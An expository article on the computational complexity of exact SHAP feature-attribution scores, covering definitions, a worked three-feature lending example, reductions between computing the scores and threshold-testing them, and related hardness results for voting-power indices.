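# The computational complexity of exact SHAP scores: computing them, testing them against a threshold, and reducing one problem to the other

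## SHAP scores and the language of computational hardness

A SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) score measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, a SHAP explanation gives one number for each input feature, such as income, age or postcode. The number is positive if the applicant's value for that feature raised the model's output on balance, and negative if it lowered it. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group of players might divide what they earned together. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

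The definition of a SHAP score fits on one line, but it ranges over every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Researchers have therefore asked for which models, and under which assumptions about the data, a computer can find the exact scores in reasonable time. They study two problems, computing all the scores and deciding whether one score exceeds a given threshold, and state their answers in terms of computational complexity.

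### The value function and the score

Take a model $F$ with $n$ features, each with finitely many possible values, and an input $x$ whose prediction $F(x)$ needs explaining. The definition also requires a probability distribution over inputs, the data distribution, because it depends on what the model would output on average if one knew only some of the features of $x$. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, write this average as a conditional expectation. For a set $S$ of features,

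$$v(S) = \mathbf{E}[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Here $X$ is a random input from the data distribution, and the condition fixes the features in $S$ to the values they have in $x$. The rule $v$ is called the value function. If $S$ contains every feature, nothing is left to average over, so $v(S) = F(x)$. If $S$ is empty, $v(S)$ is the model's average output $\mathbf{E}[F]$.

Learning feature $i$ when one already knows the features in $S$ changes the expected output by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This difference is the contribution of $i$ to $S$, and it usually depends on $S$: a guarantor matters a good deal to an applicant without collateral and perhaps not at all to one who has it. The SHAP score deals with this by averaging. Put the features in some order, reveal them one at a time, note how far the expected output moves when feature $i$ appears, and average that movement over all $n!$ orders:

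$$\mathrm{SHAP}(i) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(\pi^{<i}\cup\{i\}) - v(\pi^{<i})\Big),$$

where $\pi^{<i}$ stands for the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Many orders share the same set of predecessors. If $S$ has $k$ members, there are $k!$ ways to arrange them before $i$ and $(n-k-1)!$ ways to arrange the remaining features after it, and all of these orders contribute the same difference. Grouping them turns the average over orders into a weighted average over subsets, the form in which Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, first state the score:

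$$\mathrm{SHAP}(i) = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big).$$

Each possible size of $S$, from 0 to $n-1$, has total weight $1/n$, which is split equally among the subsets of that size. The empty set is the only subset of size 0, so it has weight $1/n$. When $n$ is large, a subset of size near $n/2$ has almost no weight, because the $1/n$ is split among so many subsets.

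### A worked example

Consider a toy lending rule with three yes/no features. The bank approves a loan if the applicant has a regular income ($X_0$) and also has either a guarantor ($X_1$) or collateral ($X_2$):

$$F = X_0 \text{ AND } (X_1 \text{ OR } X_2).$$

Let each feature independently equal 1 with probability 1/2, and let the input to explain be $(1,1,1)$, which leads to approval. Three of the eight possible inputs lead to approval, so the expected output is 3/8 when no feature values are known. The other seven values of $v$ are just as easy to find.

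| Known features $S$ | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| $X_0$ | 3/4 |
| $X_1$ | 1/2 |
| $X_2$ | 1/2 |
| $X_0, X_1$ | 1 |
| $X_0, X_2$ | 1 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 1/2 |
| $X_0, X_1, X_2$ | 1 |

With three features there are six orders of revelation. The next table lists the movement that each feature causes in each of them.

| Order | $X_0$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_0, X_1, X_2$ | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
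| $X_0, X_2, X_1$ | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $X_1, X_0, X_2$ | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_0$ | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| $X_2, X_0, X_1$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| $X_2, X_1, X_0$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Average** | **11/24** | **1/12** | **1/12** |

Income scores 11/24, and the guarantor and the collateral each score 1/12. The subset formula gives the same result. For $X_0$, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature, and 1/3 for the pair, so the score is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac38 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{11}{24}$.

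The scores fit the rule that a loan requires income and either a guarantor or collateral. An applicant who has all three could lose the guarantor and still get the loan, but the guarantor's score is above zero because the average also includes cases where the collateral is not yet known.

Every row of the second table adds up to 5/8. That is no accident of the example. Along any order the movements lead step by step from $v(\emptyset)$ to the value with all features known, and the intermediate values cancel. Averaging over orders preserves the total, which yields the efficiency identity:

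$$\sum_i \mathrm{SHAP}(i) = F(x) - \mathbf{E}[F].$$

Here $11/24 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 5/8 = 1 - 3/8$. The identity also lets someone who has the three scores and knows that the rule approves $(1,1,1)$ recover the average output, 3/8. Multiplying this by the eight possible inputs gives 3, the number of inputs that the rule approves. The scores of a logical rule can therefore be used to count its satisfying inputs, and much of the hardness theory starts from this fact.

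SHAP scores are also linear. If a model is a weighted sum of simpler models, $G = \sum_k \lambda_k F_k$, then each feature's score in $G$ is the same weighted sum of its scores in the $F_k$, because expectations are linear and the score is built from expectations by adding and subtracting. On 0/1 inputs the lending rule equals $X_0X_1 + X_0X_2 - X_0X_1X_2$, so its scores can be computed from those of the three products. In $X_0X_1$, the two features that appear score 3/8 each and $X_2$ scores 0. In $X_0X_1X_2$, the three features are symmetric, so they split $1 - 1/8$ equally and score 7/24 each. Income therefore scores $3/8 + 3/8 - 7/24 = 11/24$ and the guarantor scores $3/8 + 0 - 7/24 = 1/12$, as before.

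### What to do about unknown features

The value function has to replace the unknown features with something, and the literature contains more than one way of doing it. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare these three:

- Conditional SHAP uses the value function above. The unknown features follow the distribution they have among inputs that agree with $x$ on the known ones.
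- Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features from the data distribution without regard to the known ones, and so breaks any dependence between the two groups. Its value function is $v(S) = \mathbf{E}_z[F(x_S; z_{\bar S})]$, where $z$ is a random input that supplies the values outside $S$.
- Baseline SHAP takes the unknown features from one fixed reference input $r$, so that $v(S) = F(x_S; r_{\bar S})$. It needs no distribution at all.

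When the features are independent, knowing some of them reveals nothing about the rest, so the conditional and interventional versions give the same scores. The features in the lending example are independent. Baseline SHAP with the reference input $(0,0,0)$ gives different scores for this example, namely 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Conditional and interventional SHAP can give different scores when features are dependent. Suppose a data set contains the same fair 0/1 feature twice, as $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the model returns $X_1$. For the input $(1,1)$, conditional SHAP gives each copy a score of 1/4, since knowing either one determines the output. Interventional SHAP gives $X_1$ a score of 1/2 and $X_2$ a score of 0, because the model never uses $X_2$. People disagree about which is the better explanation, and the choice also affects how hard the scores are to compute. From here on, "SHAP score" means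 the conditional version unless stated otherwise.

### The cost of the direct method

Computing a score directly from the definition requires evaluating $v$ on every subset that lacks feature $i$ and on each of those subsets with $i$ added, which makes $2^n$ subsets in all. The first table above shows the eight subsets for $n = 3$. Every feature's score uses the same values of $v$, so computing all the scores requires no more evaluations than computing one. But this method soon becomes impractical, since 30 features require about a billion evaluations and 100 require about $10^{30}$.

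A single evaluation of $v$ can also take a lot of computation, since it averages the model's output over the possible values of the unknown features. If the features are binary, evaluating $v$ by brute force on every set of known features takes $3^n$ runs of the model, because each feature is either known, unknown with value 0, or unknown with value 1. For thirty features that is roughly $2\times10^{14}$ runs.

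These figures describe only the most obvious method, though, and a much faster one may exist. In a linear model with independent features, where feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, learning the value of feature $i$ changes the expected output by $w_i(x_i - \mathbf{E}[X_i])$ regardless of which other features are known. Every difference in the sum is therefore the same, so the score equals that expression and can be computed without going through the $2^n$ subsets. Showing that some other kind of model has no such shortcut requires an argument about all possible algorithms, and complexity theory provides tools for making one.

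### Where the scores came from

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule for dividing a group's earnings that underlies SHAP scores. It remains appealing because, as Arenas and colleagues note, it is the only rule that has all of a short list of desirable properties, including the efficiency identity. In work that Van den Broeck and colleagues date to 2014, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko showed that the rule can be used to explain the predictions of arbitrary machine-learning models. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used it to unify several existing explanation techniques and coined the term SHAP.

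Game theorists and computer scientists had meanwhile learned that Shapley values are often hard to compute. Arenas and colleagues cite hardness results for other games from as early as 1992. Bertossi, Li and colleagues proved an early result for the machine-learning form of the scores in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020). They showed that for some models, computing the SHAP score is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard") even when the features are independent, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula.

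### Classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts problems by how an algorithm's running time grows with the length of its input. An algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. For SHAP scores, the input is a written description of the model, the data distribution and the prediction to explain. Van den Broeck and colleagues assume that running the model once takes polynomial time and that all the numbers involved are fractions. Any difficulty therefore comes from the averaging rather than from running the model.

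P is the class of yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a given list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method of finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

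The standard NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A satisfying assignment is the short proof. Every problem in NP translates into SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would put all of NP into P. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in this way, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

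A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have short proofs. One example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment, since a single failing assignment proves the answer is "no".

The class #P contains counting problems. One example is to count the satisfying assignments of a formula, rather than just decide whether one exists. PP, for "probabilistic polynomial time", contains yes/no problems about such counts, such as whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. Deciding whether the count exceeds some other given number is also a PP problem.

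The lending rule, read as a formula, illustrates all four classes. It has a satisfying assignment (the NP question), it fails under some assignments (the coNP question), it has 3 satisfying assignments out of 8 (#P), and that is less than half (PP). Knowing the count answers the other three questions, so counting is at least as hard as any problem in NP, coNP or PP, and probably much harder than NP. Fortnow's summary in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) includes Seinosuke Toda's theorem that the entire polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly general classes that starts with P and NP, reduces to #P.

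### Two kinds of reduction

To show that a problem B is at least as hard as a problem A, one can reduce A to B. A Cook reduction from A to B is a polynomial-time algorithm for A that can call an oracle for B, an imagined subroutine that solves any instance of B in one step. The algorithm can call the oracle repeatedly and do further calculation with the answers. If such a reduction exists, a polynomial-time algorithm for B would give one for A, because it could replace the oracle.

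A many-one reduction is stricter. It turns an instance of A into a single instance of B with the same answer. It must return the oracle's answer unchanged, so it cannot even switch "yes" to "no".

Because of that last restriction, many-one reductions presumably distinguish NP from coNP, while Cook reductions do not. A Cook reduction can decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable by querying a SAT oracle and reversing the answer. A many-one reduction from SAT to a problem in coNP would prove NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

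Cook reductions are the natural choice when answers are numbers, because they allow arithmetic on the oracle's reply, which is often all that is needed. For example, a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs. Deciding whether it is satisfiable is easy, since it is enough to find one AND clause that does not contradict itself. Counting its satisfying assignments is #P-hard, by a reduction from the same counting problem for ANDs of ORs. Negating an AND of ORs and pushing the "not" inward gives an OR of ANDs of the same size. One oracle call gives the count for this negation, and subtracting it from $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables, gives the count for the original formula.

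Another Cook reduction computes a count from threshold questions. Suppose an oracle answers only whether a formula has more than $t$ satisfying assignments, for any chosen $t$. With $n$ variables, the count lies between 0 and $2^n$, and each call can halve the remaining range, so $n+1$ calls are always enough. For the lending rule, three calls show that the count is not more than 3, is more than 1, and is more than 2, so it is 3. PP and #P are therefore equally hard under Cook reductions, although PP problems have only yes-or-no answers.

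Van den Broeck and colleagues define their reductions between SHAP problems in Cook's sense, and "#P-hard" here always means hard under Cook reductions.

### What a hardness proof rules out

A proof that a problem is #P-hard shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for it could also be used to count satisfying assignments in polynomial time. Concluding that no such algorithm exists requires the assumption that not every counting problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has proved this, but nearly everyone in the field believes it. It would follow from P ≠ NP, since a fast way of counting solutions would also reveal whether there are any. In late November, Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On December 3, Fortnow, who also believes P ≠ NP, described the question as still open and expected no proof soon "by man or machine".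 The assumption about counting is, if anything, safer, because it could hold even if P = NP. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 settle an algebraic counterpart, about circuits that only add and multiply, but do not prove this assumption, as Computational Complexity explains.

A #P-hard problem may be solvable in far fewer than $2^n$ steps. Until recently many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving SAT for formulas with $n$ variables, three per clause, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm handles formulas with any fixed number of variables per clause and also counts the satisfying assignments. Its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is $2^{O(n \log\log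 n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$ but stays far above any polynomial. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also gives an algorithm that counts solutions in subexponential time.

None of this makes SHAP scores any quicker to compute today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that even the better of the algorithm's two variants simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. The algorithm may not help in theory either. Fortnow points out that it brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into SAT adds too many variables, and translating SHAP scores into formula counting could easily do the same.

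Hardness results also concern the worst case. If computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for some class of models, then, on the usual assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm gives the exact scores for every model in the class. The scores may still be easy to compute for particular models. Satisfiability, for example, is NP-complete, but Fortnow notes that SAT solvers can work well on the formulas people care about even if P ≠ NP.

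## Computing every score and testing one score against a threshold

A data scientist trying to explain a prediction usually asks for the scores of all the features. An auditor may only care whether one feature's score passes some limit, such as whether the applicant's postcode added more than 0.05 to the model's output. Van den Broeck and colleagues turn these two requests into two computational problems. Although the auditor's question has a one-bit answer, it is not much easier than the data scientist's when the model answers yes or no and the features are independent, because a modest number of such questions, each with a different limit, determines the score exactly.

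### The two problems

Both problems depend on a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models, such as decision trees, and a class $\mathcal{P}$ of data distributions, such as those with independent features.

- The functional SHAP problem, F-SHAP$(\mathcal{F},\mathcal{P})$: given a model from $\mathcal{F}$ and a distribution from $\mathcal{P}$, output the scores of all $n$ features.
- The decision SHAP problem, D-SHAP$(\mathcal{F},\mathcal{P})$: given a model, a distribution, a feature $i$ and a number $t$, answer whether $\mathrm{SHAP}(i) > t$.

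The inequality is strict, so the answer is "no" when the score equals $t$. The definition allows any real $t$, but an algorithm has to read $t$ as a finite string, so in practice $t$ is a fraction.

Van den Broeck and colleagues fix the input to be explained at $(1,1,\dots,1)$ in both problems, so it is not part of the data. They note that this loses no generality, because the names of a feature's values are arbitrary. If the applicant has no guarantor, one can relabel "no guarantor" as 1. This is harmless as long as the class still contains the relabelled model. Logistic regression meets this condition, since replacing $x_i$ by $1-x_i$ only changes the sign of a weight and shifts the constant. Formulas without negation do not, because relabelling $X_1$ in "$X_1$ OR $X_2$" produces "(NOT $X_1$) OR $X_2$".

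Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, use a slightly different version of the problem, in which the explained input is part of the instance and the output is the score of one named feature. Running an algorithm for their version $n$ times solves F-SHAP, so this difference does not affect what can be computed in polynomial time.

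### What counts as input

Marzouk and colleagues measure the length of an instance by the size of the model, the size of the distribution and the number of features. The size of a formula is roughly its number of symbols, and the size of a neural network depends on the number of weights and how many digits each has. If the distribution is a data set, its size includes every row.

Input length is counted in bits. The probability 1/1024 takes about a dozen bits, so an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to 1024, rather than to its number of digits, does not run in polynomial time. A longer description of the model makes the problem easier only in the sense that the running time is measured against a longer input. For example, if a model of 30 yes/no features is supplied as a table with a billion rows, brute force runs in polynomial time. The hardness results are interesting because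 formulas, trees and networks describe such tables in far less space.

Van den Broeck and colleagues state some of their results for a class that contains just one model $F$, to make clear that every oracle query in the reduction uses the same $F$ and changes only the probabilities. A reduction that had to add a feature or negate the output might leave the class, and then it would not apply to, for instance, decision trees of a particular shape. Computing the scores for a single $F$ is trivial in itself, because the number of features is fixed and brute force over the subsets takes constant time, apart from the arithmetic.

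The distribution alone can also make the problem hard as the number of features grows, even if the model is fixed. For some distributions with dependent features, D-SHAP is NP-hard even when the model just returns the value of one feature.

### From scores to thresholds, and back

An algorithm can solve D-SHAP by calling an oracle for F-SHAP once and comparing the score of feature $i$ with $t$. If both numbers are fractions of reasonable length, cross-multiplying compares them in polynomial time, so D-SHAP is no harder than F-SHAP in this case.

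The other direction is to compute the scores using an oracle that answers only threshold questions. Van den Broeck and colleagues define both problems but do not prove that this is possible. It is possible in the basic case, and the proof requires only a bound on denominators.

Take a model with outputs 0 and 1 and independent yes/no features, where feature $j$ equals 1 with probability $a_j/b_j$. Write $B$ for the product $b_1 b_2\cdots b_n$. The value $v(S)$ is the total probability of those settings of the unknown features for which the model returns 1. Each setting has a probability of the form

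$$\prod_{j\notin S}\frac{a_j \text{ or } (b_j-a_j)}{b_j},$$

which is a whole number divided by a divisor of $B$. Every $v(S)$ is therefore a multiple of $1/B$. The weights $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$ are multiples of $1/n!$, so

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(i) = \frac{k}{n!\,B}\quad\text{for some whole number } k.$$

The score also lies between $-1$ and 1, because it averages differences between numbers from 0 to 1. That leaves $2\,n!\,B+1$ candidates. Each threshold question can rule out about half of the remaining candidates, so finding the score takes $\lceil\log_2(2\,n!\,B+1)\rceil$ questions. This is less than $n\log_2 n+\log_2 B+3$, and $\log_2 B$ is at most the number of bits used to write the probabilities in the input, so polynomially many questions are enough.

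The lending rule $X_0$ AND ($X_1$ OR $X_2$) has three fair features, so $n! = 6$, and $B = 8$. Every score is a multiple of 1/48, which leaves 97 candidates, and the search needs seven threshold tests to find the right one. For the income feature $X_0$, the search runs as follows.

| Is the score greater than | Answer | Remaining candidates, in 48ths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 to 48 |
| 1/2 | no | 1 to 24 |
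| 1/4 | yes | 13 to 24 |
| 3/8 | yes | 19 to 24 |
| 7/16 | yes | 22 to 24 |
| 23/48 | no | 22 and 23 |
| 11/24 | no | 22 |

In the last question, the threshold equals the score. The inequality is strict, so the answer is "no", which rules out 23/48 and leaves 22/48 = 11/24.

The number of questions grows slowly with the number of features. With 30 fair features, the search needs 139 questions per score, or 4,170 for all thirty, whereas the sum over subsets uses about a billion values of $v$. Replacing $n!$ with the least common multiple of 1 to $n$, which is also a common denominator for the weights, reduces the 139 questions to 73. Each question may still take an enormous amount of time to answer, so the search shows only that the scores can be computed quickly if the questions can be answered quickly.

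The search changes only $t$ and keeps the model, the distribution and the feature fixed, so the argument works for any class of 0/1 models, even a class with one member. It also extends to models whose outputs are all multiples of $1/d$ between $-M$ and $M$, since their scores are multiples of $1/(d\,n!\,B)$ between $-2M$ and $2M$. Regression trees qualify, with $d$ equal to the product of the denominators of the leaf values.

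The freedom to choose $t$ matters because an oracle that only decides whether a score is positive does not obviously allow a search for the score's value. For some classes, one can get around this by moving the threshold into the model. With independent features, the model $\lambda X_i$ gives feature $i$ a score of $\lambda(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that $X_i=1$. By linearity, subtracting $\lambda X_i$ from $F$ lowers the score of $i$ by that amount, so with $\lambda = t/(1-p_i)$ the new score is positive exactly when the old one was above $t$. Regression trees and linear models allow this subtraction, but yes/no classifiers do not, because the result is no longer a yes/no classifier.

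### Counting with yes-or-no answers

The same search gives 4/48 each for the guarantor and the collateral. After 21 questions in total, we know all three scores of the lending rule, and the efficiency identity then gives its number of satisfying assignments, which is 3.

The same method works for any formula with $n$ variables, not just the lending rule. With every probability set to 1/2, we can find the $n$ scores by threshold questions. Subtracting their sum from the formula's value at $(1,\dots,1)$ and multiplying the result by $2^n$ gives the number of satisfying assignments. A polynomial-time algorithm for D-SHAP on a class of formulas would therefore make it possible to count satisfying assignments for formulas in that class in polynomial time.

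It is easy to test whether a formula in disjunctive normal form is satisfiable, but counting its satisfying assignments is #P-hard. Deciding whether one of its variables has a SHAP score above $t$ is therefore also #P-hard.

### An upper bound on the threshold problem

D-SHAP also cannot be much harder than counting if the denominators are short. We can treat the score as the result of a random draw. We draw one of the $n!$ orders of the features and, for each feature $j$, a number from 1 to $b_j$. Numbers up to $a_j$ give the feature the value 1, and the rest give it the value 0. There are $n!\,B$ equally likely outcomes.

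For each draw, run the model twice. In one run, feature $i$ and all the features before it in the order take the value 1, and the others take the values on their tickets. In the other run, feature $i$ goes by its ticket as well. Let $N^+$ be the number of draws for which the model returns 1 in the former run, and $N^-$ the number for which it returns 1 in the latter. Then

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(i)=\frac{N^+-N^-}{n!\,B}.$$

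For income in the lending rule, $N^+=44$ and $N^-=22$ out of 48 draws, so the score is 22/48 once more.

If $t=r/s$ with $r\ge 0$, the question "is $\mathrm{SHAP}(i)>t$?" becomes

$$s\,N^+ \;>\; s\,N^- + r\,n!\,B.$$

Both sides count objects that a computer can check in polynomial time, so both are #P functions. (For negative $t$, the last term moves to the other side.) A lemma in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) turns a comparison of two counts into a majority vote, which is what the class PP requires. Suppose $A$ is the number of $m$-bit strings that pass one test, and $C$ is the number that pass another. We add a bit to the front of each string. If that bit is 0, we accept when the rest passes the first test, and if it is 1, we accept when the rest fails the second. The number of accepted strings is $A+2^m-C$, which is more than half of all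 $2^{m+1}$ strings exactly when $A>C$. D-SHAP is therefore in PP for every class of 0/1 models that can be run in polynomial time, when the features are independent.

F-SHAP is not in #P because scores can be negative and are rarely whole numbers. The usual class for such problems is $\mathrm{FP}^{\#\mathrm{P}}$, the functions that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute with a #P oracle. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) uses it for exact Shapley values in databases. F-SHAP is also in this class when the denominators are short, since two oracle calls give $N^+$ and $N^-$ for one feature.

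*The Complexity of Counting II* (Beame, 2016) uses binary search for a count to prove that PP is as powerful an oracle as #P. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra credit this result to a 1986 paper by Balcázar, Book and Schöning. The same proof works for SHAP scores, with the search finding a fraction instead of a count, so if the threshold problem is easy for a class of 0/1 models with independent features, computing the scores is easy too.

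However, hardness results for the two problems are not always equally strong. If D-SHAP is NP-hard for some class, the one-call reduction shows that F-SHAP is NP-hard under Cook reductions. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the scores unless P = NP, but it does not establish the stronger result that F-SHAP is #P-hard. In the opposite direction, a #P-hardness proof for F-SHAP carries over to D-SHAP only if the binary search works, which depends on the denominators.

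### Long denominators

The argument can still work when features are dependent. Suppose the distribution is the empirical distribution of a data set with $m$ rows. Then $v(S)$ is the average of the model's outputs over the rows that agree with the explained input on $S$. If there are no such rows, Van den Broeck and colleagues set $v(S)$ to 0. At most $m$ rows match, so each $v(S)$ is a multiple of $1/L$, where $L$ is the least common multiple of $1,2,\dots,m$. $L$ has about $1.44\,m$ bits, so its length is at most proportional to the size of the input, which lists all $m$ rows. For a data set with 1,000 rows and 30 features, about 1,550 threshold questions determine a score.

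The search therefore works for data sets, and D-SHAP stays in PP. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that F-SHAP is #P-hard on empirical distributions, even for models that return a single feature's value. The search recovers those scores from answers to threshold questions, so D-SHAP is also #P-hard on these distributions, which strengthens their result.

The bound breaks down for naive Bayes distributions. In these, one root feature $X_0$ influences all the others, and the others are independent of one another once $X_0$ is known. Let the model return $X_0$. If $S$ does not contain $X_0$, Bayes' rule gives

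$$v(S)=\frac{1}{1+\rho_0\prod_{i\in S}\rho_i},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the ratio of $\Pr(X_0=0)$ to $\Pr(X_0=1)$, and $\rho_i$ says how many times likelier $X_i=1$ is when $X_0=0$ than when $X_0=1$. Each subset now brings its own denominator, because conditioning divides by the probability of what is known.

An example with four features shows the effect. Let $X_0$ equal 1 with probability 1/2, and let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each equal 1 with probability 1/2 when $X_0=0$, and with probabilities 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10 when $X_0=1$. The ratios $\rho_1,\rho_2,\rho_3$ are then 2, 3 and 5. The values of $v$ on the eight subsets of $\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}$ have denominators 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 11, 16 and 31, and the score of $X_0$ is 357361/458304. With $n$ features besides the root, there are $2^n$ such fractions to add. Their common denominator may have exponentially many digits, in which case the search would take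 exponentially many questions.

The search needs only an upper bound $D$ on the denominator of the score in lowest terms, not a common denominator. Two different fractions with denominators up to $D$ differ by at least $1/D^2$, so once the search has narrowed the score to an interval shorter than that, only one candidate is left, and the continued-fraction method finds it quickly. But for naive Bayes distributions, there is no obvious short bound on this denominator either. The lack of a short common denominator also breaks the proof that D-SHAP is in PP, which multiplies through by one.

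The model can cause the same trouble even when all the features are independent. Consider a model that reads its $n$ binary inputs as a whole number $k$ from 0 to $2^n-1$ and returns $1/(k+1)$. It runs in polynomial time and returns only fractions, so it meets all the conditions in the definition. If the features are fair, its average output is

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{2^n}\right).$$

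Any prime number between $2^{n-1}$ and $2^n$ divides exactly one of the denominators in the bracket, so it cannot cancel and must divide the denominator of the sum. For $n=30$, the product of these primes has more than 230 million digits. By the efficiency identity the scores add up to $F(1,\dots,1)$ minus this average, so they cannot all be short fractions. No algorithm can solve F-SHAP in polynomial time for models like this one, because writing out the answer takes too long. We can infer little from this about how hard it is to compute, say, the first ten digits.

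### What "exact" means for irrational scores

Logistic regression passes a weighted sum $z$ of the features through the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Even when its weights are rational, as the definition requires, most of its outputs are irrational. Van den Broeck and colleagues mention a model with weight 1 on $X_0$ and 0 on everything else. It returns 1/2 when $X_0=0$ and $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.731$ when $X_0=1$. If $X_0$ is fair and independent of the other features, its score is half the difference, about 0.1155. This number is irrational because $e$ is, so no algorithm can output it exactly as a fraction or decimal.

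The natural repair is to let the user ask for $k$ binary digits and to call the problem tractable if the running time is polynomial in $k$ and the input length. Threshold questions fit this definition well because the score lies between $-1$ and 1, so $k+1$ questions confine it to an interval of width $2^{-k}$. In the example, ten questions place the score between 59/512 and 60/512. The search never narrows the score to a single candidate, but it can produce as many digits as the user requests.

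The reduction from testing to computing, which looked trivial, now causes difficulty. To decide whether the score is greater than $t$, an algorithm with an oracle for the score's digits requests more digits until they show which side of $t$ the score is on. If the score equals $t$, they never do. For example, a feature with weight 0 has a score of exactly 0, and the digits will never show whether it is positive. An algorithm could check the weight in this case, but in general a score combines exponentially many irrational terms, and it may equal $t$, or be very close to it, for reasons that are hard to spot. The definition of D-SHAP sets no limit on the precision that such a comparison might need.

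This cannot happen with fractions of known length, because a score that differs from $t$ must differ by at least one over the product of the two denominators. For the same reason, it doesn't matter for these fractions whether D-SHAP uses "greater than" or "at least". The choice matters more for irrational scores, because computing enough digits will eventually confirm that a score is greater than $t$ but can never confirm that it equals $t$.

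The hardness proof for logistic regression still holds, because it recovers a whole number by rounding and so needs the model's average output only to a limited number of digits.

### Precedents in voting power

Voting researchers encountered the same two problems decades earlier. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. A player's influence may not be proportional to its weight. In an example from Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, three players have weights 8, 7 and 2, and the quota is 9. Any two of them win together and none wins alone, so the player with weight 2 has as much influence as the others.

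The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, measures this influence. If the players join a coalition one by one in a random order, a player's index is the probability that the coalition starts to win when that player joins. In the example, each player's index is 1/3. The index is the Shapley value of the game. It is also a baseline SHAP score for the classifier that returns 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches the quota, where $(1,\dots,1)$ is the input being explained and $(0,\dots,0)$ is the reference input.

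In 1994 Deng and Papadimitriou showed that computing the index is as hard as counting. Their construction starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks how many subsets of given numbers $s_1,\dots,s_m$ add up to $q$. Turn the numbers into weights, add a player of weight 1, and set the quota to $q+1$. The new player makes the difference exactly when the players who joined earlier weigh $q$ in total. If every subset that adds up to $q$ has the same size $k$, as a standard preparation of the numbers can ensure, then the new player is decisive in

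$$k!\,(m-k)!\times(\text{number of solutions})$$

of the $(m+1)!$ orders. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the target 5. The solutions are $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, both of size 2. The extra player is decisive in $2!\cdot2!\cdot2=8$ of the 120 orders and has an index of 1/15. Anyone who knows that the index is 1/15 can work backwards to the two solutions.

In this construction, there are more than $N$ solutions exactly when the index exceeds $N\,k!\,(m-k)!/(m+1)!$. Deciding whether such a count exceeds a given number is PP-hard, so testing a Shapley–Shubik index against a threshold is PP-complete, as is the baseline version of D-SHAP for the corresponding classifiers. This hardness result is stronger than the one from binary search because it uses a many-one reduction, with a single threshold question.

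Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra proved a closely related result about a player who belongs to two games, such as an airline choosing between two alliances. Deciding in which game the player has the higher index is also PP-complete, both for the Shapley–Shubik index and for the Banzhaf index, which counts coalitions instead of orders. Comparing the scores of two features in one model is a different problem, with its own hardness results.

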